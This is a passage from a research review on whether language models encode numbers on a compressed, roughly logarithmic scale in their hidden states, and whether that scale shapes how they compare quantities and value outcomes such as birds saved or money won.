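*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) supports a logarithmic scale, although it is the paper best known as evidence against one. Zhu, Dai and Sui gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained probes to recover the numbers from the hidden states. The paper states that the probes predict log₂(x) instead of x in all the experiments, because the numbers cover such a wide range that predicting them directly could give erroneous results.

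The "linear" in the title describes the probe:

log₂(x) ≈ w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. Doubling a number moves the hidden state the same distance along the probe's direction, whether from 10 to 20 or from a million to two million, so the scale is logarithmic. Zhu and colleagues also trained small neural networks as probes to check whether the relation was curved, and these did no better than the linear ones.

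Later researchers have often missed that Zhu and colleagues found a linear code for the logarithm of a number. Cacioli writes that they found linear targets to work better than logarithmic ones, and reconciles this with the distance results by noting that a logarithmic curve is almost straight over short stretches. But the two sets of results never conflicted, and a logarithmic curve is far from straight between 10 and 10 billion. AlQuabeh and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues' paper as an example of the assumption that models space numbers evenly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner, who adapted the method, describe the finding correctly.

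No one in this dispute has yet shown an evenly spaced scale. The closest result comes from PLS, where the researchers supplied an evenly spaced target and still got an index below 10 in five of six models.

Zhu et al. and Yuchi et al. both chose a logarithmic target for their probes in advance and did not compare it with others. The probes' success shows that a model's hidden state has a direction along which position follows the logarithm of the number, but the same hidden state may contain other directions with other spacings.

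A high R² is also weak evidence, because a probe that detected only the number of digits would reach about 0.99 on the artificial problems in both studies. The errors are more informative. If numbers are evenly spread within each digit length, guessing from the number of digits alone gives a median error of around 60%. Yuchi and colleagues found errors of 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers for Mistral 7B, so their probes must have detected much more than the number of digits.

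In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, fewer than half of the probes' estimates at any layer were within 1% of the true number. This is consistent with work on digit codes, which suggests that models represent a number's approximate size and its exact digits in different forms.

Yuchi and colleagues also tested how the errors depend on the size of the number, by using the probes' estimates to decide which of two numbers of up to nine digits was larger. Accuracy declined when the numbers were within a factor of two of each other and fell to chance when they were within about 15%, but it did not decline as the numbers grew. This matches Weber's law and supports the assumption behind the earlier noise estimates that errors have the same spread on a logarithmic scale for every number.

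In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, Zhu and colleagues' probes give about the same estimate for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10 the estimates are close to the true values, but they become noisier in late layers. The team suggests that the model first estimates a number's size from its length and then refines the estimate.

Studies differ on where the scale is clearest. The layers that AlQuabeh and colleagues selected for PCA were among the first eight in five of the six models. *Do Large Language Models Perceive Orderly Number Concepts as Humans?* reports that the order of numbers is strongest in shallow layers and then declines in two phases. Cacioli's distances, however, fit a logarithm best in later layers. These results need not contradict each other, because the studies used different measures, but they make it hard to say which version of the scale a model would use in a valuation.

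### One number line or several

Tidy test sentences may make the scale look simpler than it is. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B using numbers from web pages, where they can be prices, years, ages or populations. They sorted the numbers by order of magnitude, from single digits to hundreds of millions.

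A probe recovered the order of magnitude moderately well, with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on numbers it had not been trained on. But when Bassi and Tomar averaged the hidden states for each order of magnitude, the averages did not lie along a line. The main direction captured only 40% to 62% of the variation between them, and the numbers did not clearly progress from small to large. It took four or five directions to capture 90%, whereas one was enough for how deeply a bracket is nested.

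They also used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many separate features, to look for features that track magnitude in the Gemma models. None of the 20 features that varied most with magnitude rose or fell steadily as the numbers grew.

Models may still have a compressed scale despite these results, since a probe can find a usable direction in a layout that looks disorderly overall. But the results suggest that a number's context strongly affects its position. Yuchi and colleagues' probe had the same trouble with scientific papers. A question about saving birds is much simpler than a web page, but it also differs from "The number 70 is a quantity", and nobody has mapped the number line inside such questions.

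The directions that encode numbers in hidden states also depend on the task. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, put the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about counting, comparison, arithmetic and order, and compared the results in BERT, GPT-2 and two versions of Qwen 2.5. The numbers kept nearly the same positions relative to each other in every task, but the directions were mostly different. In the version of Qwen trained further on mathematics, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another.

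A magnitude direction found in one task may therefore be the wrong one to examine or change in another. An experiment that tries to change how much a model values birds by moving hidden states along a direction learned from comparison questions could fail for this reason alone.

Even the compression may vary between tasks. On a compressed scale, 8 and 9 should be more alike than 1 and 2, which psychologists call the size effect. Hu and colleagues found the size effect across tasks in BERT. In the mathematical version of Qwen, it appeared in sentences about larger numbers and the next number, but not in those about smaller numbers or the previous number. The differences between 1 and 9 are small, so this result needs repeating on a wider range. If it holds up, we can't assume a model has a single scale, and the scale would need to be measured separately for each valuation task.

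### Why models might compress numbers

Efficient coding, one explanation for the human number line, could also explain the compression in models. In neuroscience, the limited capacity that a code must use efficiently is the range within which a neuron can respond. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* explains that an efficient code favours values that matter for behaviour as well as common ones. A language model's capacity is limited because it has to fit numbers into the same hidden states as everything else it represents, not because of neural fatigue or energy use.

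Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, derive what this implies for numbers. Suppose that a model places each number n at a position φ(n) between 0 and 1, and that a fixed amount of noise blurs every position. Two neighbouring numbers are easier to tell apart the more space there is between them, so precision near n is proportional to the local spacing φ′(n). Let p(n) be how often n occurs. If training rewards precision in proportion to frequency, the best code maximises the average of ln φ′(n), weighted by p(n), while all the spacings together add up to 1. The solution is

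φ′(n) = p(n)

Each number takes up space on the scale in proportion to how often it occurs, so its position equals the share of all occurrences that are no larger than it. If 40% of the numbers in a text are below 10, they take up 40% of the scale.

The shape of the scale now depends on the frequencies. If p(n) is proportional to 1/n, so that 100 occurs a tenth as often as 10, then φ(n) is proportional to ln n, so the scale is logarithmic. In such text, the numbers from 10 to 99 occur about as often in total as those from 100 to 999, so each tenfold range takes up the same amount of space on the scale.

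Real text comes fairly close to this. Cacioli counted about six million occurrences of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that frequency falls as n^−0.77. A number ten times as large therefore appears about a sixth as often, compared with a tenth as often under n^−1. Cacioli considers this close enough, arguing that any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 leads to roughly logarithmic compression.

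That range seems generous. In the derivation by Wu and colleagues, a frequency of n^−α gives a scale of n^(1−α) when α is below 1. An α of 0.5 would give a square-root scale, and Cacioli's 0.77 gives about n^0.23, which is compressed but not logarithmic. The difference is easy to see on a scale that runs from 1 to 1,000:

| Scale | Position of 10 | Position of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 10% |
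| Predicted from the web frequencies (n^0.23) | 18% | 49% |
| Logarithmic | 33% | 67% |
| Fitted to the models' distances (n^0.01) | 33% | 66% |

The theory correctly predicts that small numbers get more space because they are common, but the models compress numbers more than this simple version predicts. The web documents may not match the text these models learned from, and a different assumption about what training rewards would change the formula. Wu and colleagues call the derivation idealised.

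If frequency shapes the scale, models trained on text with more large numbers should compress less. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop study of nine base models whose training text is documented. They counted the whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 in the four collections of training text and estimated each model's compression with PCA. As predicted, models were less compressed when frequency fell less steeply with number size in their training text. Less compressed models were also better at comparing numbers, which suggests that the PCA estimate measures something relevant to behaviour.

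However, four collections of text provide only four frequency curves to compare. Models trained on the same collection probably also share a design and a tokenizer, and any of these could affect the scale. Cacioli shows a suitable frequency curve and a compressed scale without changing either, so the evidence is also correlational.

There is a further complication. A model that predicts text has good reason to represent how common each number is, and Zhou, Fu and colleagues, in *FoNE*, state that the input vectors of number tokens mainly reflect their frequency. If frequency falls as n^−0.77, then

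ln p(n) = constant − 0.77 × ln n

A direction that tracked the logarithm of frequency would therefore look like a logarithmic scale of size. Cacioli's noun control is evidence against this explanation, since the distances between nouns hardly followed frequency. But nouns differ in meaning in more ways than numbers do, and those differences could hide an effect of frequency. Comparing round numbers with nearby ones would be a better test, because 500 is much more common than 487 but almost the same size.

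Cacioli notes that determining what causes the compression would require training models on text with altered number frequencies. Fu and colleagues may have already done part of this work. They trained models on text in which numbers had been swapped between documents, which broke the link between numbers and their surroundings but should have left overall number frequencies much the same. Measuring the spacing between numbers in those models' hidden states would show whether frequency alone is enough to produce a compressed scale.

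### Larger numbers and larger models

Studies that reach large numbers mostly used small models, and the study with the largest models used very small numbers:

| Study | Largest number | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 9 | BERT, GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Wu and colleagues | 40 | 17 models, 0.6 to 72 billion parameters |
| Cacioli | 1,000 | Three model families, 7 to 8 billion |
| Awad and colleagues | 10,000 | Nine base models |
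| Bassi and Tomar | Hundreds of millions | Three models, 2.6 to 9.2 billion |
| Yuchi and colleagues | Just under 1 billion | Seven models, 7 to 8 billion |
| Zhu and colleagues | Just under 10 billion | Three models, 7 to 13 billion |

Cacioli's direct comparison of logarithmic and linear distances stops at 1,000, below the smallest number in the bird survey. For millions and billions, the best evidence comes from probes trained to predict a number's logarithm. These probes work well, so models clearly hold the rough size of such numbers in a form that a linear readout could use. Models probably don't space the numbers evenly, because a billion would then have to lie a million times as far out as a thousand. Models rescale their hidden states at every layer, so small numbers would all end up in practically the same place. Some compression is therefore close to unavoidable, but no one has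 tested whether it is logarithmic, stronger or weaker.

AlQuabeh and colleagues tested real quantities in the millions by asking Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B for the populations of cities and countries. They took the hidden state at the question mark, before the model had written anything. These states followed the order of the populations only loosely, with rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.62, so the team considers the index unreliable here. In the larger model, the states followed the order of birth years more closely (0.84), with gaps that halved from one group to the next. A logarithmic scale can hardly explain this halving, because on such a scale the step from 1800 to 1900 is almost as long as the step from 1900 to 2000.

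These states represent numbers that the model is about to write, which in a valuation would include its offer in dollars. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) studied models that continue a series of measurements. A probe on the hidden states predicted the order of magnitude of the next number with over 90% accuracy before the model wrote it. If models represent an offer of $80 in the same way before writing it, the compression of the dollar amount could cancel the compression of the number of birds.

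There is less evidence on model size. In Zhu and colleagues' study, Llama 2 13B encoded numbers no more precisely than Llama 2 7B, and Mistral 7B encoded them more precisely than both. This suggests that model family matters more than size, at least within that range.

Wu and colleagues tested models from five families, with up to 72 billion parameters, and in every model found individual neurons whose activity follows the numbers from 1 to 40. The best neuron's correlation with the number ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 on numbers not used to select it. When the researchers ranked neurons by linear correlation, they found only ones that became steadily more or less active as the numbers grew. When they allowed for curved relationships, they also found neurons that respond most to one number and less to those on either side. These neurons made up 43% of the top group in Llama 3.1 70B and none of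 it in Qwen 2.5 72B.

Large models therefore represent number size strongly, but this experiment does not show how they space the numbers. A set of neurons that each respond most to a different number could cover 1 to 40 evenly or cluster at the lower end. Results from small models also can't be assumed to hold for larger ones. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found repeating patterns, like those behind the digit codes, in the input vectors of a range of open models, but not in those of OLMo 2 32B.

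The models with the best-documented valuations, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, are closed, so outside researchers cannot examine their hidden states. The closest match among open models is probably Llama 3 70B, whose donations fell steeply as the number of victims rose in Raiyan's study. Wu and colleagues found number neurons in its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, but only for numbers up to 40. Repeating Cacioli's distance analysis on either model, with numbers from 1 to 3,000,000, would show how far apart the quantities in those donation appeals are in its hidden states.

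## Whether models use the compressed scale in comparisons and choices

Models seem to make some use of a compressed scale when they judge which of two quantities is larger, but the measured effects are small, and other information about the numbers often matters more. There is less evidence about decisions. Researchers have read utilities and economic concepts from hidden states and changed some choices by altering those states, but nobody has published an experiment that changes how a model represents quantity while it values lives or goods.

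### Comparing quantities

Pairs of digits are a poor test of whether a model uses approximate sizes, because it can compare the digits exactly. Cacioli therefore wrote quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and asked models which was larger. The larger quantity in each of the 1,500 pairs was between 1.05 and 3 times the smaller one. On a noisy logarithmic scale, accuracy should depend on this ratio and not on the difference between the quantities:

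| Model | Accuracy | Weber fraction | Better predictor of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | Ratio |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | Difference |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | Ratio |

People's Weber fractions for numbers are typically between 0.10 and 0.25, so Llama and Qwen appear similar to people in this respect. But the estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen.

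Llama's accuracy also rises less steeply than a Weber fraction of 0.20 implies as the ratio between the quantities grows. It was right 75% of the time when the quantities differed by 5%, and 89% of the time when one was three times the other. A noisy logarithmic scale with that Weber fraction would give about 57% and almost 100%. Llama must therefore use some other information for close pairs, and noise in the scale can't explain its errors on threefold differences. Misreading "three dozen", or a preference for answering A, would produce such errors.

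Mistral favoured one answer position and scored 50% when the quantities were plain digits, such as 47 and 83. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has the number scale but lacks a working readout for comparisons. But Llama and Mistral were both right at least 97.6% of the time on the prompts for the first patching experiment, which also compared digits. Mistral's 50% score is therefore more likely due to the wording of the prompt than to a missing readout.

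With durations and distances, Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing (47% to 50%), even though their hidden states space these quantities logarithmically too. Cacioli takes this as evidence that an orderly layout doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. However, the pairs mixed units, so comparing 1 year with 200 days also required converting one into the other. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if the models represented equal quantities in different units as dissimilar. They did, but Cacioli never ran the single-unit version, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes.

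### Pushing hidden states along the magnitude direction

Accuracy that depends on ratios is only indirect evidence, because other ways of comparing quantities could also fail more often on close pairs. Patching is the direct test. Cacioli's first attempt used pairs of digits, which the models already compared almost perfectly, so the pushes had little room to change anything. The second attempt used quantities in mixed forms:

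| Model and layer | Average change in the answer's probability | Compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 2.8 points | 4.1 times |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest number scale) | 0.1 or 1.1 points (the paper gives both) | 1.2 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 1.1 points | 2.9 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest number scale) | 0.1 points | 2.3 times |

At Llama's layer 5, stronger pushes had stronger effects and moved the answer the expected way. Llama therefore probably uses this direction early on, but a change of 2.8 points is small for a model that was right 78.6% of the time without any push. At layer 23, where the distances between numbers follow a logarithm most closely, the pushes had barely more effect than random ones.

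Cacioli's pushes along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers also mattered mainly in early layers, but there they had about 70 times the effect of pushes in random directions. Early layers may therefore rely more on the number of digits than on a smooth scale of size, though the two studies measured effects differently.

Late layers may still use size despite the weak result at layer 23. Many directions would have fitted Cacioli's 26 numbers perfectly, and Cacioli tested only one of them. That direction did line up with the main axis along which the numbers varied, but the model may also store size along other directions. If it stored size along five directions and used the value that most of them gave, changing the value along one would not affect its answer, even though it used all five.

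A model has to carry information about a number from the number's token to the end of the prompt, where it writes the answer. Pushing the hidden state along the scale at the number's token has no effect after that transfer, even if the model relied on the scale earlier. To show that a model doesn't need the scale, researchers would have to remove every trace of size from its hidden states and find that the model could still compare quantities.

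Zhu and colleagues found a clearer effect in arithmetic. While the model wrote the answer to an addition problem, they pushed its hidden states along the direction that tracks that answer. Pushes at layers 14 to 19 produced a larger answer in 73% of cases, far more often than a control intervention did. Any increase counted as a success, so the result does not show how much larger the answers became.

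This direction represents the number a model is about to write, which in a valuation would be its offer in dollars. The experiment therefore suggests that models use such a direction when they produce a number. It doesn't show that the number of birds in a question affects the offer.

### The gap between probes and answers

A model can hold the information it needs to compare two numbers and still give the wrong answer. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They also trained a linear classifier to tell from the hidden state at the end of the question which number was larger. The classifier was right at least 93.5% of the time for every model, while the models' own answers were right 50% to 70% of the time:

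| Model | Classifier | Model's answers | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with an added objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 55% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99% | 70% | 96% | 99% |
| Average of all seven | 96% | 57% | 92% | 95% |

The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from many labelled pairs while each model saw one worked example. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number, so their scores near 50% are weak evidence of how well they can compare numbers. The gap may also shrink in larger models. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the questions correctly, though outsiders cannot probe its hidden states.

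In four of the seven models, the classifier ranked close pairs of numbers much better than the probes' noisy size estimates did. Those models must therefore work out the order from something more precise than the sizes the probes recover, and their digit codes are an obvious candidate.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, removed about 80% of the errors. In another version, Yuchi and colleagues added an objective that rewarded hidden states from which a classifier could easily tell which number was larger. This raised average accuracy by another 3.2 points, although Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse. They conclude that better internal representations lead to better answers.

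However, the added objective improved how the models represented the result of the comparison. When Yuchi and colleagues instead rewarded accurate representations of the numbers' sizes, the models' answers did not become more accurate. The models mainly lacked a way to turn information they already had into an answer.

Something similar could happen in valuations. A model might represent 200,000 birds accurately but never have learned to use that number when making an offer, because few texts show what the same person would pay for different numbers of birds. The readout would then be the reason the offer doesn't vary with the number of birds, so a less compressed scale would not change it.

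Across the seven models, probes of the first three layers predicted how well each model answered, even though those early probes were not very accurate. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that later representations arrive too late to be useful. Their suggestion fits Cacioli's finding that pushes have the most effect in early layers. But a correlation across seven models is weak evidence, and the team did not alter hidden states while the models were answering.

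### Quantities with units

Valuation questions usually state outcomes as a number of units or things, such as tonnes of food or years of life. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied how models combine a number with its unit. They asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger.

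The correct answer depends on the sign of

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, and the logarithms are base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first bracket is 1.96 and the second is −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger.

All seven models did well when the margin was far from zero and made more errors as it approached zero. The team also read the margin from Qwen3 4B's hidden states much more accurately on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one. Both results would be expected if models converted the two quantities to a shared logarithmic scale and compared their positions.

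But a cruder account predicts the models' preferences better. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each model favoured one quantity over the other, using different sets of features. These are the shares of variation (R²) that two of the sets explained for Qwen3 4B's comparisons of metric lengths:

| Features | All pairs | Pairs within a factor of about 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
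| Which number is larger, and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The second set doesn't show how much larger the number or the unit is. In the example, 110 cm has the larger number and 1.2 m has the larger unit, and the model's answer depends largely on how much weight it gives to each. It seems to combine these rough cues instead of comparing both lengths on one scale.

Interventions support this account. Sasaki and colleagues searched for the parts of the hidden state that carry the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, then replaced them with the corresponding parts from other questions. This changed the answers as predicted more often than replacing the parts that represented each quantity on a shared scale. Replacing the shared-scale parts still worked better than chance, so the models may have such a scale but rely on it less. The team cautions that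 its account does not uniquely identify the computation.

These results show that language models can compare quantities in different units when the quantities are far enough apart, so the failures Cacioli found with durations and distances are not a general limit. Reasoning can also change how a model makes the comparison. In the answers Sasaki and colleagues examined, a version of Qwen3 4B that reasons in writing often converted the units explicitly.

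The hints that Sasaki and colleagues identified exist only when a prompt contains two quantities. A prompt that mentions only 2,000 birds gives the model no second number to compare. Evidence about comparisons is therefore more directly relevant to forced choices than to offers for a single outcome.

Models represent numbers along different directions in different tasks, so a direction found in one task may not work in another. But Hu and colleagues found that a linear transformation largely converts one task's layout into another's, with correlations mostly between 0.80 and 0.90. A researcher could therefore find the magnitude direction in comparison questions and convert it into the one for valuation questions. This evidence covers only the numbers 1 to 9, and nobody has yet tried the conversion on a valuation.

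### Digit strings in a decision

Models tend to treat numbers partly as strings of characters, and this seems to affect their choices in at least one kind of decision. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, and compared the ratings with two measures of distance.

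One measure was edit distance, the number of digits one has to change, add or remove to turn one number into the other. The other was a numerical distance based on logarithms:

distance = 1 − e^(−|ln x − ln y|)

The numerical distance equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so it depends only on their ratio. On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Replacing the logarithmic measure with the plain difference lowered the combined figure to 57%, so the ratings reflect both compression and the digits. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers weakened the influence of edit distance but did not remove it.

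The team then built a decision in which the two measures disagree. A model needs a compound with a concentration of 785 parts per million and can choose between test tubes containing 685 and 791. The second is much closer in size, but the first differs from 785 by only one digit. These are the shares of wrong choices:

| Model | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
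| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

Probes of Llama 3.1 8B found both numerical distance and edit distance in its hidden states. The numerical distance probe's estimates also correlated with edit distance (0.39), though some correlation is expected because numbers close in size tend to share digits. Marjieh and colleagues did not alter the hidden states, so it is plausible but unproven that these representations influence the model's choices.

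A model that judged quantities partly by their digits could also undervalue large differences. Edit distance counts the digits added, removed or changed, so 2,000 is one step from both 3,000 and 20,000, and two steps from 200,000. This might make small models' valuations less sensitive to quantity. It probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's valuations, because GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong test tube but often valued cleaner water less when the area grew.

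### Utilities, pain and wagers

If a model turns quantity into value, some of its hidden states should reflect how much it prefers an outcome. Mazeika and colleagues looked for this by training linear probes to predict the utilities they had estimated from each model's choices. The probes took as input the hidden states for one outcome at a time, without the alternative.

In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The probes also worked better in deeper layers. This suggests that large models represent something like the value of an outcome before comparing it with another. A later step may therefore compute the answer from a value that already depends on quantity.

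But these probes don't show what role the number scale plays. Mazeika and colleagues trained them on many kinds of outcomes and do not report testing whether the probed utility changes when only the quantity changes. They also do not report intervening on the utility directions, and they retrained the model when they wanted to change its utilities.

Other experiments show that directions related to value can influence what a model does. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction that reflects whether a model is on the right track with its task. Steering, or adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, changed how confident the model claimed to be and how often it backtracked. In the same paper, training models to prefer a certain word also raised that word's position on the axis. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), steering models towards positive or negative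 feeling shifted their later choices, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Neither paper varied the size of a quantity.

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) comes closest to testing the hypothesis. In its experiment, Gemma 2 9B played a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure, often with an intensity from 1 to 10. Probes could recover both the kind of feeling and its stated intensity from the hidden states. Steering along the direction from pain to pleasure changed how strongly the model favoured 2 over 3.

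That result is about the difference between pain and pleasure, not the size of a number. Bianco and Shiller could read the intensity but did not steer along it. The model also almost always avoided option 3 when it came with pain, so a rating of 8 could hardly have more effect than a rating of 3. Because pleasure always came with option 2 and pain with option 3, the direction may partly encode which option the prompt mentioned.

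A study of wagers shows that being able to read a concept from a model is not enough to establish that the model uses it in its choices. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect, people's tendency to take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. They found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated paper outcomes from settled ones, including in prompts they had not used to find it. They then steered the model along this direction while it chose wagers between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

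The median change in wager was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs for pushes both ways along the direction. If the direction controlled wagers, pushing one way should have raised them and pushing the other way should have lowered them.

Walsh and Barkett first found that wagers were about 84 francs higher for each standard deviation a prompt lay further along the direction. After they controlled for the prompt's subject, the amount at stake and similar features, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. In research on quantity, a correlation between position on the magnitude direction and a stated value could disappear under similar controls.

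The failure to change wagers is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the direction hardly controlled even the judgement it was supposed to represent. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each situation as paper or realized, steering towards "realized" raised the share of that answer only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. A better intervention might still have affected the wagers. If the model usually writes round wagers, a small effect could also leave the median change at zero.

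A model's choices also may not follow a familiar value curve. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) compared Gemma 2 9B's choices between gambles with expected utility theory and with a version of prospect theory that compresses gains by raising them to the power of 0.88. Neither theory reproduced the model's pattern of preferences.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment changes the magnitude direction while a model values lives, animals or goods, so the claim that valuations draw on the compressed scale has no direct support. Nor has anyone shown that the compression carries over into the values a model states or the choices it makes. Numbers are spaced roughly logarithmically in hidden states, and utilities estimated from forced choices are also roughly logarithmic, but this resemblance does not show that one causes the other. The evidence for the two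 also comes largely from different models.

The experiment is feasible with an open model whose choices respond to quantity. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose saving 2,000 birds or some fixed alternative. With the logarithmic utility from the earlier worked example, changing 2,000 to 20,000 in the prompt should raise the probability of choosing the birds to about 87.5%. A change to the hidden states would have to reproduce this effect.

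A sensible first step is to replace the number's entire hidden state, at several layers, with the state from a prompt containing 20,000. This is fairly easy in Llama 3.1 because, without commas, the two prompts differ only at the number's second token. If replacing that token's state at an early layer has the same effect as rewriting the number in the prompt, the researchers know they have the right place.

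Researchers could then replace only the part of the state that lies along the magnitude direction. If this has nearly the same effect as replacing the entire state, the valuation depends on that direction. If it has little effect, the model probably takes the quantity from its digit codes or from other directions. They could also remove the magnitude direction and check whether the model still prefers larger numbers of birds.

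Offers in money would be harder to interpret, because a push might change the number the model writes without changing its representation of how many birds there are. Zhu and colleagues' pushes made answers to addition problems larger in this way. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) changed a model's free choice of number from 17 to 15 by increasing a single activation just before the answer. Researchers could reduce this risk by changing only the hidden states for the number of birds, and by checking that the same change does not alter answers to unrelated questions about money.

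Even a clear effect on choices would not show whether compression makes valuations flat. The researchers would also need to push the representation along the compressed scale in several equal steps and measure how much utility each step adds. Equal increases would fit a linear readout, while increases that grow much larger with each step would fit a readout that undoes the compression.

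## What happens when quantities are valued side by side

If a fixed representation of numbers makes a model's valuations insensitive to quantity, they should stay insensitive when one prompt contains several quantities, because showing 2,000 birds next to 200,000 does not make a noisy representation of either number more precise.

### Rating wins and losses

With money, the curve can become almost straight. The main evidence comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, in which Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose one of 20 sums, from £0.20 to £12. The prompt described a game with a 50% chance of the win or loss, and the model rated the outcome from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The ratings show how a model connects money with words about feelings, but they don't show that it feels anything.

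The experiment had three conditions:

- **Single evaluation.** Each outcome had its own prompt.
- **Earlier ratings in view.** The model rated one outcome at a time, but each prompt also contained its previous questions and answers.
- **Joint evaluation.** One prompt listed all 40 wins and losses, and the model returned a numbered list of ratings.

Marks and Vollberg ran each model 30 times per condition and fitted the curve

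rating = β × N^r

where N is the sum in pounds, β is the rating for £1 and r is the magnitude exponent. Losses had their own β and r, with a minus sign in front. In single evaluation, the nine models with training beyond text prediction had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37.

Two of the nine, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, also went through the other conditions. They then did a second study about stocks that had risen or fallen by 0.2% to 12%, in which they rated how it would feel to discover that they owned the stock. Each cell gives the exponent for gains and then for losses:

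| Condition | Kimi K2.5, money | GPT-5 nano, money | Kimi K2.5, stocks | GPT-5 nano, stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single evaluation | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.26, 0.30 |
| Earlier ratings in view | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.52, 0.57 |
| Joint evaluation | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 |

A £12 win is 60 times as large as a £0.20 win. On Kimi's fitted curve, it counts for 2.3 times as much in single evaluation, 10 times as much when earlier ratings are visible, and 51 times as much in joint evaluation. The ratio was highest in joint evaluation even though the joint prompt included an instruction to treat each trial as an independent scenario.

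Joint evaluation also changed the form of the answer, and asking for a list of 40 ratings may by itself encourage a model to spread them out. The condition in which the model could see its earlier ratings avoids this problem because it still gave one rating at a time. Exponents in that condition also rose on average, though by less, and runs differed widely. Some produced a nearly straight line and others almost a step, possibly because early answers constrain later ones. For example, a model that has given £0.50 a rating of 30 has only 20 points left for all larger wins.

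The tenth model, Llama 3.1 405B, was a base model, trained only to predict text. Its exponent in single evaluation was about 0.07, so the flatness probably doesn't come only from later training. This result is preliminary because the provider withdrew the model before the main experiment and the data come from an older prompt that left out the 50% chance. Llama also never rated several sums together.

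### The same sums in other questions

Number codes alone also can't explain why several models' ratings followed quite different curves for wins and losses, since £10 is the same number in both cases. Gemini 3 Flash had an exponent of 0.15 for wins and 0.35 for losses. It gave wins of up to £2 an average rating of about 38, and losses of the same size about −10. Eight of the nine models had a higher β for wins than for losses. These differences must arise after the model reads the number.

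The models mostly followed expected value when choosing between gambles and sure amounts, including the five models whose acceptance rates were already evidence against the noise account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 83.5% of the gambles whose expected value was higher than the sure amount and 10.8% of those whose expected value was lower. Llama 3.1 70B took 73.0% and 21.2%. Llama 4 Maverick was the clearest exception, taking few of either kind (31.9% and 22.8%).

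In the stock study, Kimi and GPT-5 nano almost always chose the option with the highest expected value in single evaluation, where each choice had its own prompt. Their ratings of the same percentages, however, had exponents of 0.26 to 0.43. Each choice still puts outcomes side by side, so the same underlying values can produce both good choices and flat ratings when each percentage is rated alone.

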